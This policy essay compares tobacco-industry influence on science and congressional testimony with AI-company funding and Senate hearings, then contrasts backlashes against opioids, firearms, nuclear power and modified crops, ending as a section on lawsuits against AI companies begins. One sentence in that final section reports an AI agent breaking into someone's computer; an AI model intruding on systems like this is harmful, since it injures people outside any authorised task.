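The Council for Tobacco Research, founded in 1954, gave cigarette makers access to respectable scientists. John Hill, who ran their public relations firm, persuaded the chief executives that funding science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By 1986 the council could say it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers.

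Both numbers were true, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, as historical research summarised in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) shows. Lawyers often chose the projects. They refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and preferred studies that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the funded science was good, which made it more valuable to the companies. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, the defence showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

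The Tobacco Institute took experts directly to legislators. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) traced one case through the industry's files. In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published a 16-country study concluding that banning tobacco advertising had not reduced smoking. The cover named J.J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor in New York, as editor, but an employee of British American Tobacco had written the study.

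Boddewyn presented the study at House hearings in 1986, 1987 and 1989. The Tobacco Institute asked for him and three other academics to be invited to the 1989 hearing, which concerned a bill to protect children from cigarettes. Its memo afterwards listed him as testifying "on behalf of the industry". A footnote in his written statement that year disclosed that the industry had financed the study, but not who had written it.

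A legislator with a good adviser could have found the study's main weakness without knowing about the money. The study did not account for cigarette prices or people's incomes, both of which can affect smoking more than advertising does. A later study of 22 countries accounted for both and found that complete advertising bans did reduce smoking, while partial bans had little or no effect.

Cigarette companies did much the same abroad when secondhand smoke became a political issue. According to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, Philip Morris planned regional teams of "independent" experts whose work American lawyers would oversee. In Europe, the company looked for scientists with no previous connection to tobacco who might testify against restrictions.

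### Industry ties and scientific conclusions

In a study published in 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured how closely scientists' ties to the tobacco industry were related to their conclusions about secondhand smoke. They checked for these ties among the authors who wrote 106 reviews of the research, published between 1980 and 1995. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* summarised the results.

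| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that secondhand smoke is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic and date, and for whether it had been peer reviewed. The authors' ties to the industry were the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion.

These figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. The effect on a legislator is similar either way. A committee that invited one scientist from each side for balance would have seen an even split, even though scientists with no industry ties were split 65 to 10. Readers of the reviews had little chance of correcting for this, since three-quarters of the articles didn't say who funded them.

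### The hearing of April 1994

The best-known tobacco testimony came on 14 April 1994, when the chief executives of seven tobacco companies appeared together before a House subcommittee on health chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. The hearing followed similar accusations about nicotine levels from the FDA commissioner and an ABC News broadcast.

William Campbell of Philip Morris testified first, and much of what he said sounded technical. According to the transcript in PBS Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, he told members that filters alone removed 35 to 45 percent of the nicotine and that his company checked nicotine at only two points in manufacturing. He argued that smoking was not addictive because it didn't intoxicate anyone, and that 90 percent of those who quit did so without help. He took the 90 percent figure from the Surgeon General's 1988 report, whose main conclusion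 was that cigarettes are addictive.

When a member asked, each of the seven men said he believed nicotine was not addictive. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard also said the data did not convince him that smoking causes death, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). Under pressure, the executives agreed to give the subcommittee their companies' animal research and internal memos. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds refused to hand over trade secrets until Waxman threatened him with a subpoena.

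The hearing led to a criminal investigation. Marty Meehan, a Massachusetts congressman and former prosecutor, sent the Justice Department a memo listing crimes the executives might have committed, and the department's procedures required it to make at least a preliminary inquiry. In July 1995 Waxman told the House that a grand jury would consider perjury charges, according to the Congressional Record's *Tobacco and America's Youth* (1995). By 1998 more than a dozen lawyers and about as many FBI agents were working on the case.

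Justice Department investigators had already given up on perjury by then because it is difficult to prosecute anyone for a "belief", according to Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. The executives had an argument to defend theirs. Philip Morris told a federal advisory committee the same year that scientists had no agreed definition of addiction, so whether a substance was addictive was largely a matter of opinion, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The investigators moved on to fraud and false statements to the FDA. A biotechnology firm that had bred high-nicotine tobacco for Brown & Williamson pleaded guilty to a minor charge. In September 1999 the department closed the investigation without indicting any cigarette company or executive. On the same day it filed the civil racketeering suit announced in *United States Sues Cigarette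 Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999).

The 1994 hearing produced no law, although Waxman had hoped to restrict smoking in public places. That November the Republicans won the House. Waxman lost his chairmanship, his investigation ended, and Bliley took over the full committee. Bliley had told the hearing that he would "be damned" if his constituents in the industry were sacrificed to political correctness. He had received more money from tobacco interests than anyone else in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *GOP Wins Spell Brighter Days for Tobacco Firms*.

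The hearing did not start the states' lawsuits either. Mississippi sued less than six weeks later, but its lawyers had been working on the case since 1993. The hearing contributed a set of sworn denials, given on television by the industry's most senior executives. Leaked documents that contradicted them began to appear almost immediately. The documents would have hurt the industry anyway, but they did more damage because people had just watched the executives say the opposite.

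All seven men had left the industry by mid-1996, though executives change jobs for many reasons. Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026) recounts how, in January 1998, several of the tobacco chiefs who appeared before Bliley's committee accepted that nicotine was addictive or that smoking harmed health. The science had barely changed in four years, but the companies now wanted Congress to approve the national settlement they had negotiated in 1997, and further denials would have made that harder.

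### Technology companies and AI researchers

Technology companies also pay for a great deal of university research, including research on the dangers of their own products. To measure how much, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at four leading universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto). They searched the professors' websites and CVs for links to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

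| | Funded directly by a company | Any financial link, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages exclude the more than two-fifths of professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine. If none of the excluded ethics researchers had any link, the 97 percent would drop to 65 percent. Abdalla and Abdalla also examined 17 opinion articles on AI and society in the journals *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had at least one author with a past or present link to one of the companies.

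Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The four elite universities they studied attract more company money than most, so the figures don't describe academics in general. The evidence also can't show that the companies meant to influence anyone, because no lawsuit had yet exposed the relevant documents, as lawsuits did for tobacco. Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that technology companies, unlike cigarette makers, are widely thought to have done more good than harm. Their paper discloses that one of them had been an intern at Google.

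In Abdalla and Abdalla's figures, 48 of the 83 professors with known funding across all areas of AI had received company money directly. That is 58 percent, the same as for the ethics researchers, so the companies don't seem to have singled out their potential critics. More importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded researchers concluded, which is what made Barnes and Bero's study so damaging. The figures show that the companies have the opportunity to influence research, but not that they have used it.

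They do give some examples of companies trying. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive subjects. Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had paid for it. Yet Google dismissed a critical report on its academic grants because a rival, Oracle, had funded the group behind it.

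People who warn about AI also have financial backers. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe, was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. A foundation doesn't sell anything, but it can still choose to fund people who share its concerns.

### Who has testified about AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first testified to Congress in May 2023. Ban and colleagues' published data end in 2018, and the longer series used in *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, ends in 2022, so neither can show who has shaped the debate since. Four prominent Senate hearings give some idea of the range of witnesses.

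| Hearing | Company executives | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus, retired professor |
| Judiciary subcommittee, July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, professors |
| Judiciary subcommittee, September 2024 | None | Helen Toner, William Saunders, David Evan Harris and Margaret Mitchell, all formerly at large AI companies |
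| Commerce Committee, May 2025 | Sam Altman, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | None |

Although the totals are even, the individual panels were unbalanced. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the first three hearings, on the dangers of AI. Ted Cruz, a Republican, chaired the last, on staying ahead of China, and heard only from companies. Four hearings are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit Ban and colleagues' account of chairs who choose witnesses to suit their purposes.

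An expert's past link to a company may reveal little about their views on regulation. Marcus sold a business to Uber and briefly worked there, and Bengio co-founded Element AI. Both companies are on Abdalla and Abdalla's list, so both men would count among the 97 percent, yet both urged senators to regulate AI firmly.

Some of the most influential meetings left no transcript. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI with more than 150 participants, including the heads of most of the large technology companies. Outsiders cannot check what these executives told senators or later compare it with what their companies knew.

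Altman's two appearances show why that record is useful. In 2023 he proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models. Two years later, when AI had become more powerful, he told Cruz's committee that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. He may have lost faith in the government's ability to run such a scheme, or he may have been responding to the party in power, which didn't want one. Because he testified in public, senators can at least ask him why he changed his position.

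### When experts disagree

In 1994 a legislator could find out who was right about smoking by ignoring experts paid by cigarette companies, because the rest mostly agreed. The same approach would not settle much about AI. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, at about 5 percent. But between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10 percent or more. AI has advanced a great deal since then and many of them may have changed their minds, but researchers still agree far less about AI's risks than experts did about lung cancer.

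Doubt about AI is weaker evidence of bad faith than doubt about smoking was, because experts sincerely disagree about AI. Cigarette companies had to pay to sustain a controversy that would otherwise have died out. An AI company that wanted to delay a law could find sincere experts on either side without paying anyone, and a legislative committee couldn't easily tell whether their testimony reflected a real dispute or the company's choice of witnesses.

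A legislator also can't be sure whether an AI company gains more from playing down the dangers of its technology or from stressing them. Cigarette executives always played down the danger of smoking, but Altman and Amodei told senators that their technology could do enormous harm, and Amodei warned that it might help people make biological weapons within two or three years. They may have been right, but a frightening account of AI also makes a product sound powerful, and a licensing system could keep out smaller competitors, much as the 2009 tobacco law favoured Philip Morris. A legislator who discounted everything a company said would ignore its warnings as well as its reassurances.

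The other difference is who holds the knowledge. Doctors could follow smokers and show that smoking caused cancer without Philip Morris's help. It was harder for outsiders to learn how the companies designed their cigarettes. Campbell told Waxman's subcommittee that FDA staff had toured his factories and seen everything. But when the agency's investigators visited Brown & Williamson, they knew to ask about genetically altered tobacco only because Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, had secretly told them about it.

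For AI, far more of what legislators need is of this second kind. Outside researchers can study how chatbots affect their users, but they can't examine unreleased models, which often include the companies' strongest. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that even for released models, academics often need the company's cooperation, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What legislators could do about it

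One answer is to keep the industry out. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires member countries to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, and many of them limit their officials' contact with cigarette companies. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Excluding the industry suits a product that governments want people to stop using and whose effects they already understand. Most governments want their citizens to use AI, and a law written without anyone who has built a large model could easily require something impossible or miss the real danger. Companies that can't testify would also still lobby in private, where they aren't under oath and nobody keeps a transcript.

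If companies are going to be heard, legislators can at least find out who is paying the other witnesses. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to publish a full list of funders online, and the House could similarly add company money to its disclosure form. This would be easy and worth doing, but judging by Boddewyn's footnote, it may achieve little. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only reveals that a problem exists. They would prefer that people who study technology's effects on society take no money from the companies, and they suggest housing these researchers outside computer science departments. Universities would then have to find the money elsewhere, and the researchers might lose touch with how the systems work.

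Restoring Congress's own expertise would help more than disclosure, which doesn't help a member who can't follow the argument. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team that does some of the former work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Supporters of a new OTA want an office that answers to committees, with staff who can sit beside members and tell them when a witness is wrong. The obstacle is political, since party leaders closed the first OTA and a later majority could close a new one.

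But even a good adviser needs access to the systems. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws that would force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine these systems. Former employees are the other source of information, as the hearing of September 2024 showed, but they can speak freely only if the law protects them from agreements like the one Wigand signed and those OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign.

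Committees could also ask better questions without passing any law. In 1994 members asked the seven executives about nicotine in a way that let them answer with what they believed, which prosecutors couldn't disprove. If a member had asked whether any scientist at their companies had ever concluded that nicotine was addictive, each executive would have had to admit it, say he didn't know, or tell a lie that documents could expose. The same kind of question would work on the head of an AI company. A member could ask which safety tests the company's newest model had failed and who had decided to go ahead.

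## Backlash against opioids, firearms, nuclear power and modified crops

Cigarette makers paid the states, raised their prices and stayed profitable. Backlashes have affected other industries differently. Opioid companies also paid, and the best known no longer exists. Gun makers persuaded Congress and many state legislatures to shield them from most lawsuits over gun crime. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors, and European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops, although there was little evidence that either had harmed the public.

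### Opioids

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in 1996 and assured doctors that it carried little risk of addiction. Prescriptions soared and many patients became addicted. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026) links the opioid epidemic to more than 900,000 American deaths since 1999, including deaths from heroin and illegally made fentanyl.

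Most early lawsuits against opioid makers failed, as smokers' first suits against cigarette makers had. Levin and Lytton report in *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity* that the drug makers won all but one of these cases without a trial. Plaintiffs' lawyers then gathered more evidence and made their claims more specific, and judges became more receptive. State attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Purdue in 2016, and the federal courts eventually assigned about 3,000 opioid suits to one judge in Ohio. Many of the plaintiffs were cities and counties, which relied heavily on public nuisance, a claim Mississippi had used against cigarette makers.

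Most of the large companies settled between 2021 and 2026. The amounts below are maximums, and all but Purdue's come from an official summary by the National Opioid Settlement (2024).

| Company | Maximum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (distributors) | $21 billion | 18 years |
| Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family | $7.4 billion | 15 years |
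| Walgreens | $5.52 billion | 15 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | up to 9 years |
| CVS | $4.90 billion | 10 years |
| Teva | $3.34 billion, plus overdose medicine or more cash | 13 years |
| Walmart | $2.74 billion | up to 6 years |
| Allergan | $2.02 billion | 7 years |

Companies are still agreeing to smaller settlements. In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay the federal government a further $315 million, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026). The same month, Davidson (2026), in *Texas part of $773M opioid settlement with Albertsons*, reported that the grocery chain and a group of states had reached a deal, which was not yet final. Pattani (2026), in *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness*, expects opioid settlements to total about $60 billion over nearly two decades. That is about 3.5 times Meta's maximum payment to the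 states, and less than a third of what the cigarette makers owed for the first 25 years of their settlement.

The distributors agreed to pay but said they "strongly dispute the allegations", and described the deal as a step towards resolving the government claims, according to Fortune (2021). McKesson's share was $7.9 billion, or about $440 million a year, at a time when its annual revenue was well over $200 billion. The deal also requires the distributors to pool their shipping records to spot suspicious orders. It bars Johnson & Johnson from selling opioids for ten years, which had little effect because the company had already stopped in 2020.

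States and local governments must spend at least 85 percent of their opioid settlement money on reducing the damage from opioids, a condition the 1998 tobacco settlement lacked. They reported spending or committing about $3.7 billion in 2025, but Pattani found little oversight. CBS News' *Dubious buys raise alarm over local control of opioid cash* lists $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, and $130,000 for surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana.

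The companies may have paid more than the law required. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson, holding that selling a lawful product was not a public nuisance. Ohio's supreme court rejected nuisance claims over product sales in December 2024 (ABA Journal, *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*). A federal appeals court then cancelled a $650 million judgment against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart (Mealey's, *6th Circuit Vacates $650M Judgment*, 2025). Referring to the national settlements, Peter Weinberger, a lawyer for the two Ohio counties that had won that judgment, said the state ruling "undermines the very legal basis that drove this result".

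Other courts disagree. In October 2025 an appeals court revived a $2.5 billion nuisance suit over the opioid epidemic in part of West Virginia after the distributors had won at trial (Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025)). But most of the companies had already settled. As in the 1998 tobacco settlement, governments obtained billions of dollars on a legal theory that might have failed on appeal.

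### Purdue's bankruptcy

Purdue comes closest to the collapse people imagine when they talk about Big Tobacco. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, and the next year it agreed to plead guilty to federal crimes. The company admitted paying doctors speaking fees to get them to prescribe its drugs, and falsely telling the government that it had an effective system for keeping the pills off the black market.

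The Supreme Court blocked Purdue Pharma's first bankruptcy settlement in June 2024 because it would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. Under the revised deal, people who keep their right to sue the family receive less money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. A federal judge sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026, and the settlement took effect on 1 May. That day the Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion and Purdue about $900 million, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (2026).

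Purdue then ceased to exist, and its factories passed to Knoa Pharma, whose board the states appointed. Knoa still makes opioids but may not market them. The settlement also bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and requires the release of more than 30 million documents, which could give researchers an archive comparable to the tobacco one.

The punishment looks milder from the victims' side. Federal penalties came to $8.3 billion, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million so that the states' settlement could go ahead. The Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. They had taken about $10.7 billion out of the company between 2008 and 2018, though they say nearly half of that went to taxes. Victims who qualify can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each. Prosecutors charged no employee or owner in the case, and the judge said that "those who started the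 epidemic will not serve a sentence".

The settlements came too late to explain the fall in opioid prescribing. American pharmacies filled about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012 and 143 million in 2020, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the first national settlement came in 2021. Prescribing fell as doctors became more cautious and states tightened their rules, and publicity from the lawsuits probably contributed. Deaths kept rising because many people who were addicted moved to heroin and then fentanyl.

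### Firearms

On 30 October 1998, less than four weeks before the tobacco Master Settlement Agreement, New Orleans sued the gun industry over the public cost of shootings. About 30 cities and counties had followed by the spring of 2000, according to *Lawsuits Against Gun Manufacturers* (Nagata, 2000), a briefing for Michigan legislators. Gun deaths had been falling since 1993, so the main cause of the lawsuits was the states' success against tobacco companies.

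Nagata suggests that the cities may not have thought they needed to win, because enough simultaneous lawsuits might force the gun industry to negotiate. The industry was much smaller than tobacco, with annual sales of $1.4 billion compared with $48 billion. New Orleans argued that guns without built-in locks were defective. Chicago and Detroit called the flow of guns to criminals a public nuisance. San Francisco and Los Angeles objected to advertising that presented guns as making a home safer.

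Gun makers answered that their products were legal and worked as intended, and that whoever fired the gun was responsible for the injury. This defense was stronger for them than for the cigarette makers. Nagata notes that everyone knows guns are dangerous, that the tobacco cases involved a cover-up, and that gun owners are not chemically dependent on their guns. Judges dismissed the suits by Cincinnati, Bridgeport and Miami-Dade County early on.

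One gun manufacturer gave in, as Liggett had among the cigarette makers. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, the largest, agreed with the federal government and some states and cities to make about 80 changes to how it designed and sold guns. It promised internal locks within two years and, within three, new guns that only an authorised user could fire. Gun owners boycotted the company, and its owner sold it. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement, and most of the changes never happened.

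The firearms industry meanwhile asked legislators for protection. In February 1999, less than four months after New Orleans sued it, Georgia barred its own cities from doing the same, and 34 states eventually passed immunity laws. Congress followed with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which had sponsors from both parties and which President Bush signed on 26 October 2005. *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2010), published by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, presents the law as a defence against "shameless attempts to bankrupt the American firearms industry".

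The 2005 law bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over the criminal use of a gun. It also required courts to dismiss such suits that were already pending, according to its text on the federal site govinfo. Its findings begin by citing the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The main exception allows suits against a company that caused the injury by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns.

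By 2023, Levin and Lytton could find no case in which a plaintiff had won a lasting judgment against a gun manufacturer for injuries caused by a criminal. Families of children and staff murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School obtained a $73 million settlement in 2022, but the money came from insurers of Remington, which had already dissolved in bankruptcy. American manufacturers made 3.9 million guns in 2000 and 11.3 million in 2020. The manufacturers' legal immunity helped make this growth possible, though demand for guns must explain most of it.

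States have begun to use the exception. New York passed a law in 2021 requiring gun companies to take reasonable precautions against trafficking and allowing people to sue those that don't. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge, and New York says at least nine states have such laws, according to the Miami Herald's *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits*. Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, reports that an appeals court allowed a challenge to New Jersey's version to proceed in September, and considers that law invalid.

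Claims that don't rest on such a law still fail. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the 2005 act barred the case. Howe explains in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that the Court accepted that the companies knew of some illegal sales, but found that Mexico had not adequately alleged that they set out to help those sales.

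The cities might have lost even without the act. But Levin and Lytton note that some courts were becoming more receptive before 2005, and they warn against judging a line of lawsuits by its early defeats. The opioid plaintiffs had about twenty years to improve their case, while the cities had at most seven before Congress passed the act.

### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, estimates that the radiation released gave the two million people living nearby an average dose well below that of a chest X-ray. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed the injury claims of about 2,000 residents for lack of evidence that the radiation could have caused their illnesses.

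Opponents of nuclear power had more success with licensing than with claims for damages. The NRC issued no new operating licences for about a year. It then required better control rooms, more training and evacuation plans for the surrounding area, and utilities had to alter partly built plants. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant. In 1989 its owner agreed to close the finished plant, which had cost about $6 billion and had never sold power commercially.

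The nuclear industry responded by setting up an institute to inspect its members' plants and spread good practice. Utilities finished many of the reactors they had started, so nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11 percent in 1979 to nearly 20 percent in the early 1990s. Utilities had ordered 41 reactors in 1973, but they placed no orders from 1979 until the late 2000s, and they cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

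Researchers disagree about how much of this the backlash caused. Reactor orders had fallen to a handful a year by 1975, four years before the accident. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates added heavily to the cost of any project that took a decade to build. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that construction costs were already rising steeply for American reactors completed before Three Mile Island.

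The backlash may still have contributed to the cost increases, because it had begun before the accident. Campaigners challenged reactors at licensing hearings throughout the 1970s, and a 1971 court ruling forced the government to review each plant's environmental effects. Lovering and her co-authors also found much milder cost increases in several other countries, and falling costs in some periods, so steep increases were not inherent in the technology.

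But regulation is only part of the explanation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, attributes more than half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the standard reactor equipment, such as supervising workers on site. Some of that supervision may have been a response to safety rules. Two reactors in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, also point to construction problems. They had political support and federal loan guarantees, yet they cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

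The accident therefore didn't start the collapse in orders. It probably prolonged the collapse, and it made reactors already under construction more expensive.

Nuclear companies had these troubles despite a legal limit on accident damages, which could not protect them from regulators, hostile counties or their own construction costs. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the commercial industry barely existed, because manufacturers would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The act capped liability for an accident at $560 million, with private insurers covering the first $60 million and the government the rest. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a fund that reactor owners must pay into after an accident, and the limit is now about $16 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, including legal costs, which was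 far below the cap.

### Genetically modified crops

Scientists add genes to crops mainly so that the plants resist insects or survive weedkiller. American farmers began planting these crops on a large scale in 1996. In March that year, after long insisting that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". That autumn, unlabelled shipments of American soya, with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, reached European ports. European consumers had no evidence that the soya was harmful, but they had just learned not to rely on official reassurance about food.

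Campaigners concentrated on supermarkets and governments. British chains began removing modified ingredients from their own-brand food in 1998. Monsanto, the leading developer, ran newspaper advertisements in Britain that summer, but a leaked report by its pollster described a collapse in public support. The European Union approved no new modified crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products.

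The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's halt on approving modified crops. The WTO ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe. The EU had ended the halt by then. It had introduced labelling rules and, in May 2004, allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn.

European farmers have grown very little of these crops since. The only modified crop they plant commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half did. But European farmers feed their livestock large amounts of imported modified soya, because they would struggle to replace it cheaply. Europe restricts modified products most strictly where shoppers would notice them and where doing without them costs little.

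In the United States, modified varieties now cover more than 90 percent of the land planted with maize, soya and cotton. The FDA decided in 1992 to judge a new food by its properties rather than by how it was made, so companies didn't need a special approval that opponents could block. Farmers also liked the crops because they saved work, and this gave the industry allies in every farm state.

Companies in the United States still faced lawsuits, but mostly over lost sales. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay $750 million to rice growers after traces of its unapproved modified rice turned up in the national crop and foreign buyers stopped importing it. The industry also faced state labelling laws. Vermont's took effect in July 2016, and within weeks Congress overrode it with a national standard that let companies disclose the information through a scannable code. In May 2016 the National Academies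 of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had found no substantiated evidence that these crops posed greater health risks than conventional ones.

### Comparing the five industries

| | Tobacco | Opioids | Firearms | Nuclear power (US) | Modified crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | Very strong | Very strong | Certain, but someone else pulls the trigger | Weak for Three Mile Island | None found for health |
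| Identifiable victims | Yes, though jurors blamed smokers | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | Farmers who lost sales |
| Damaging internal documents | Millions of pages | Millions of pages | Few | Minor role | Minor role |
| Substitutes | Few for addicted smokers | Other painkillers, and illegal drugs | Few for people who want a gun | Coal and gas | Conventional crops |
| Political protection | Strong until the mid-1990s | Weak | Very strong | Liability cap, but local opposition | Strong in the US, weak in Europe |
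| Government's stake | Medical bills, tax revenue | Medical and policing costs | Medical and policing costs | Promoter, licensor and early insurer | Farm exports (US), trust in food safety (Europe) |
| Main result | Payment | Payment, and Purdue's end | Immunity | No new orders for decades | Restriction in Europe, growth in the US |

Governments that sued tobacco and opioid companies could point to injured people, large medical bills and incriminating documents, and the companies paid. The cities that sued gun makers also had the injuries and the bills, so those are not enough by themselves. The documents may have made the difference, but judges and legislators ended many of the cities' suits before trial, so the cities may have had little chance to obtain any. Levin and Lytton expect that litigation would be an effective way to get information the gun industry has been reluctant to provide.

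Gun makers won legal immunity more because of their customers' political influence than because of the safety of their products. Many gun owners vote based on gun policy, and they can appeal to a constitutional right. Smokers rarely campaigned for Philip Morris, and Purdue had no comparable movement behind it. Nuclear companies got their liability cap without popular support because the government wanted the industry to exist and acted before there were any accident victims.

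Nuclear power and modified crops faced the heaviest restrictions, though the evidence of harm was weakest for them. Plaintiffs suing for damages have to prove an injury, but when a company needs permission before it can build or sell, the burden of proof is on the company, and opponents can succeed by creating doubt or delay. It is also easier to restrict a product when buyers have an alternative. A utility could burn coal and a supermarket could buy ordinary soya, but no government could expect tens of millions of smokers to stop at once.

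Sales kept growing for gun makers and American seed companies. Both had organised customers who valued the product and legislators willing to override hostile states or cities. A government's financial interest did not consistently help or hurt an industry, since it led the states first to sue the cigarette makers and later to protect them.

### How far five cases can be trusted

Six factors can explain five outcomes in many ways, and the table does not show which explanation is right. Hindsight may also have biased the ratings. In 1990 most observers would have rated tobacco's political protection as high as that of guns, and it looks weaker now partly because the tobacco companies lost.

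The histories are not independent either. New Orleans copied Mississippi's tobacco lawsuit when it sued gun makers, and gun makers sought immunity quickly because they had watched what was happening to tobacco companies. Each industry's experience changes what the next one's opponents and lobbyists do, so a past pattern may stop holding once people know about it.

A more serious problem is that people remember these backlashes because they were large. In 2002 teenagers in New York sued McDonald's over their obesity, and journalists asked whether fast food was the next tobacco. The plaintiffs never won damages, and about half the states passed laws against similar suits. Lawsuits claiming that mobile phones caused brain cancer also failed in American courts in the early 2000s. Few people now cite either as a precedent. A list of every industry once compared to tobacco would contain many more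 cases in which little happened.

Choosing only companies that paid would mislead in the other direction. *Meta joins a list of corporations that have settled cases* (Chapman, 2026) lists Meta's payment alongside $20 billion from BP for an oil spill, $16.65 billion from Bank of America over mortgage investments and a $5.5 billion offer from Johnson & Johnson over talc. All three companies are still in business. By contrast, lawsuits over asbestos, which is not among the five cases here, drove dozens of its manufacturers into bankruptcy, starting with the largest in 1982.

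The contrast between Europe and the United States over modified crops is stronger evidence than the other cases. The product was the same in both places, so the technology alone did not determine the outcome. The contrast can't show whether the BSE scandal, the approval rules or farmers' influence mattered most, because the two places differed in all three.

A few cases can still disprove a general rule. Gun makers did not pay despite proven deaths, so such proof does not guarantee that an industry will pay. A product can also lose its market without proven harm, as Monsanto's modified crops did in Europe.

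## Lawsuits against AI companies

By December 2026 at least twelve US states had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and people who blame a chatbot for a death or an injury had filed dozens of private suits. Most of these cases follow the same pattern as the tobacco and Meta cases, in which a company tells customers that its product is safe and some of them, often children, are harmed. Others concern people who never used the product, such as the owner of a computer that an AI agent broke into, or anyone who might die if a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon. American courts mostly handle claims about past harm, and much of the harm to these people has not happened yet.

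### Private suits over deaths and self-harm

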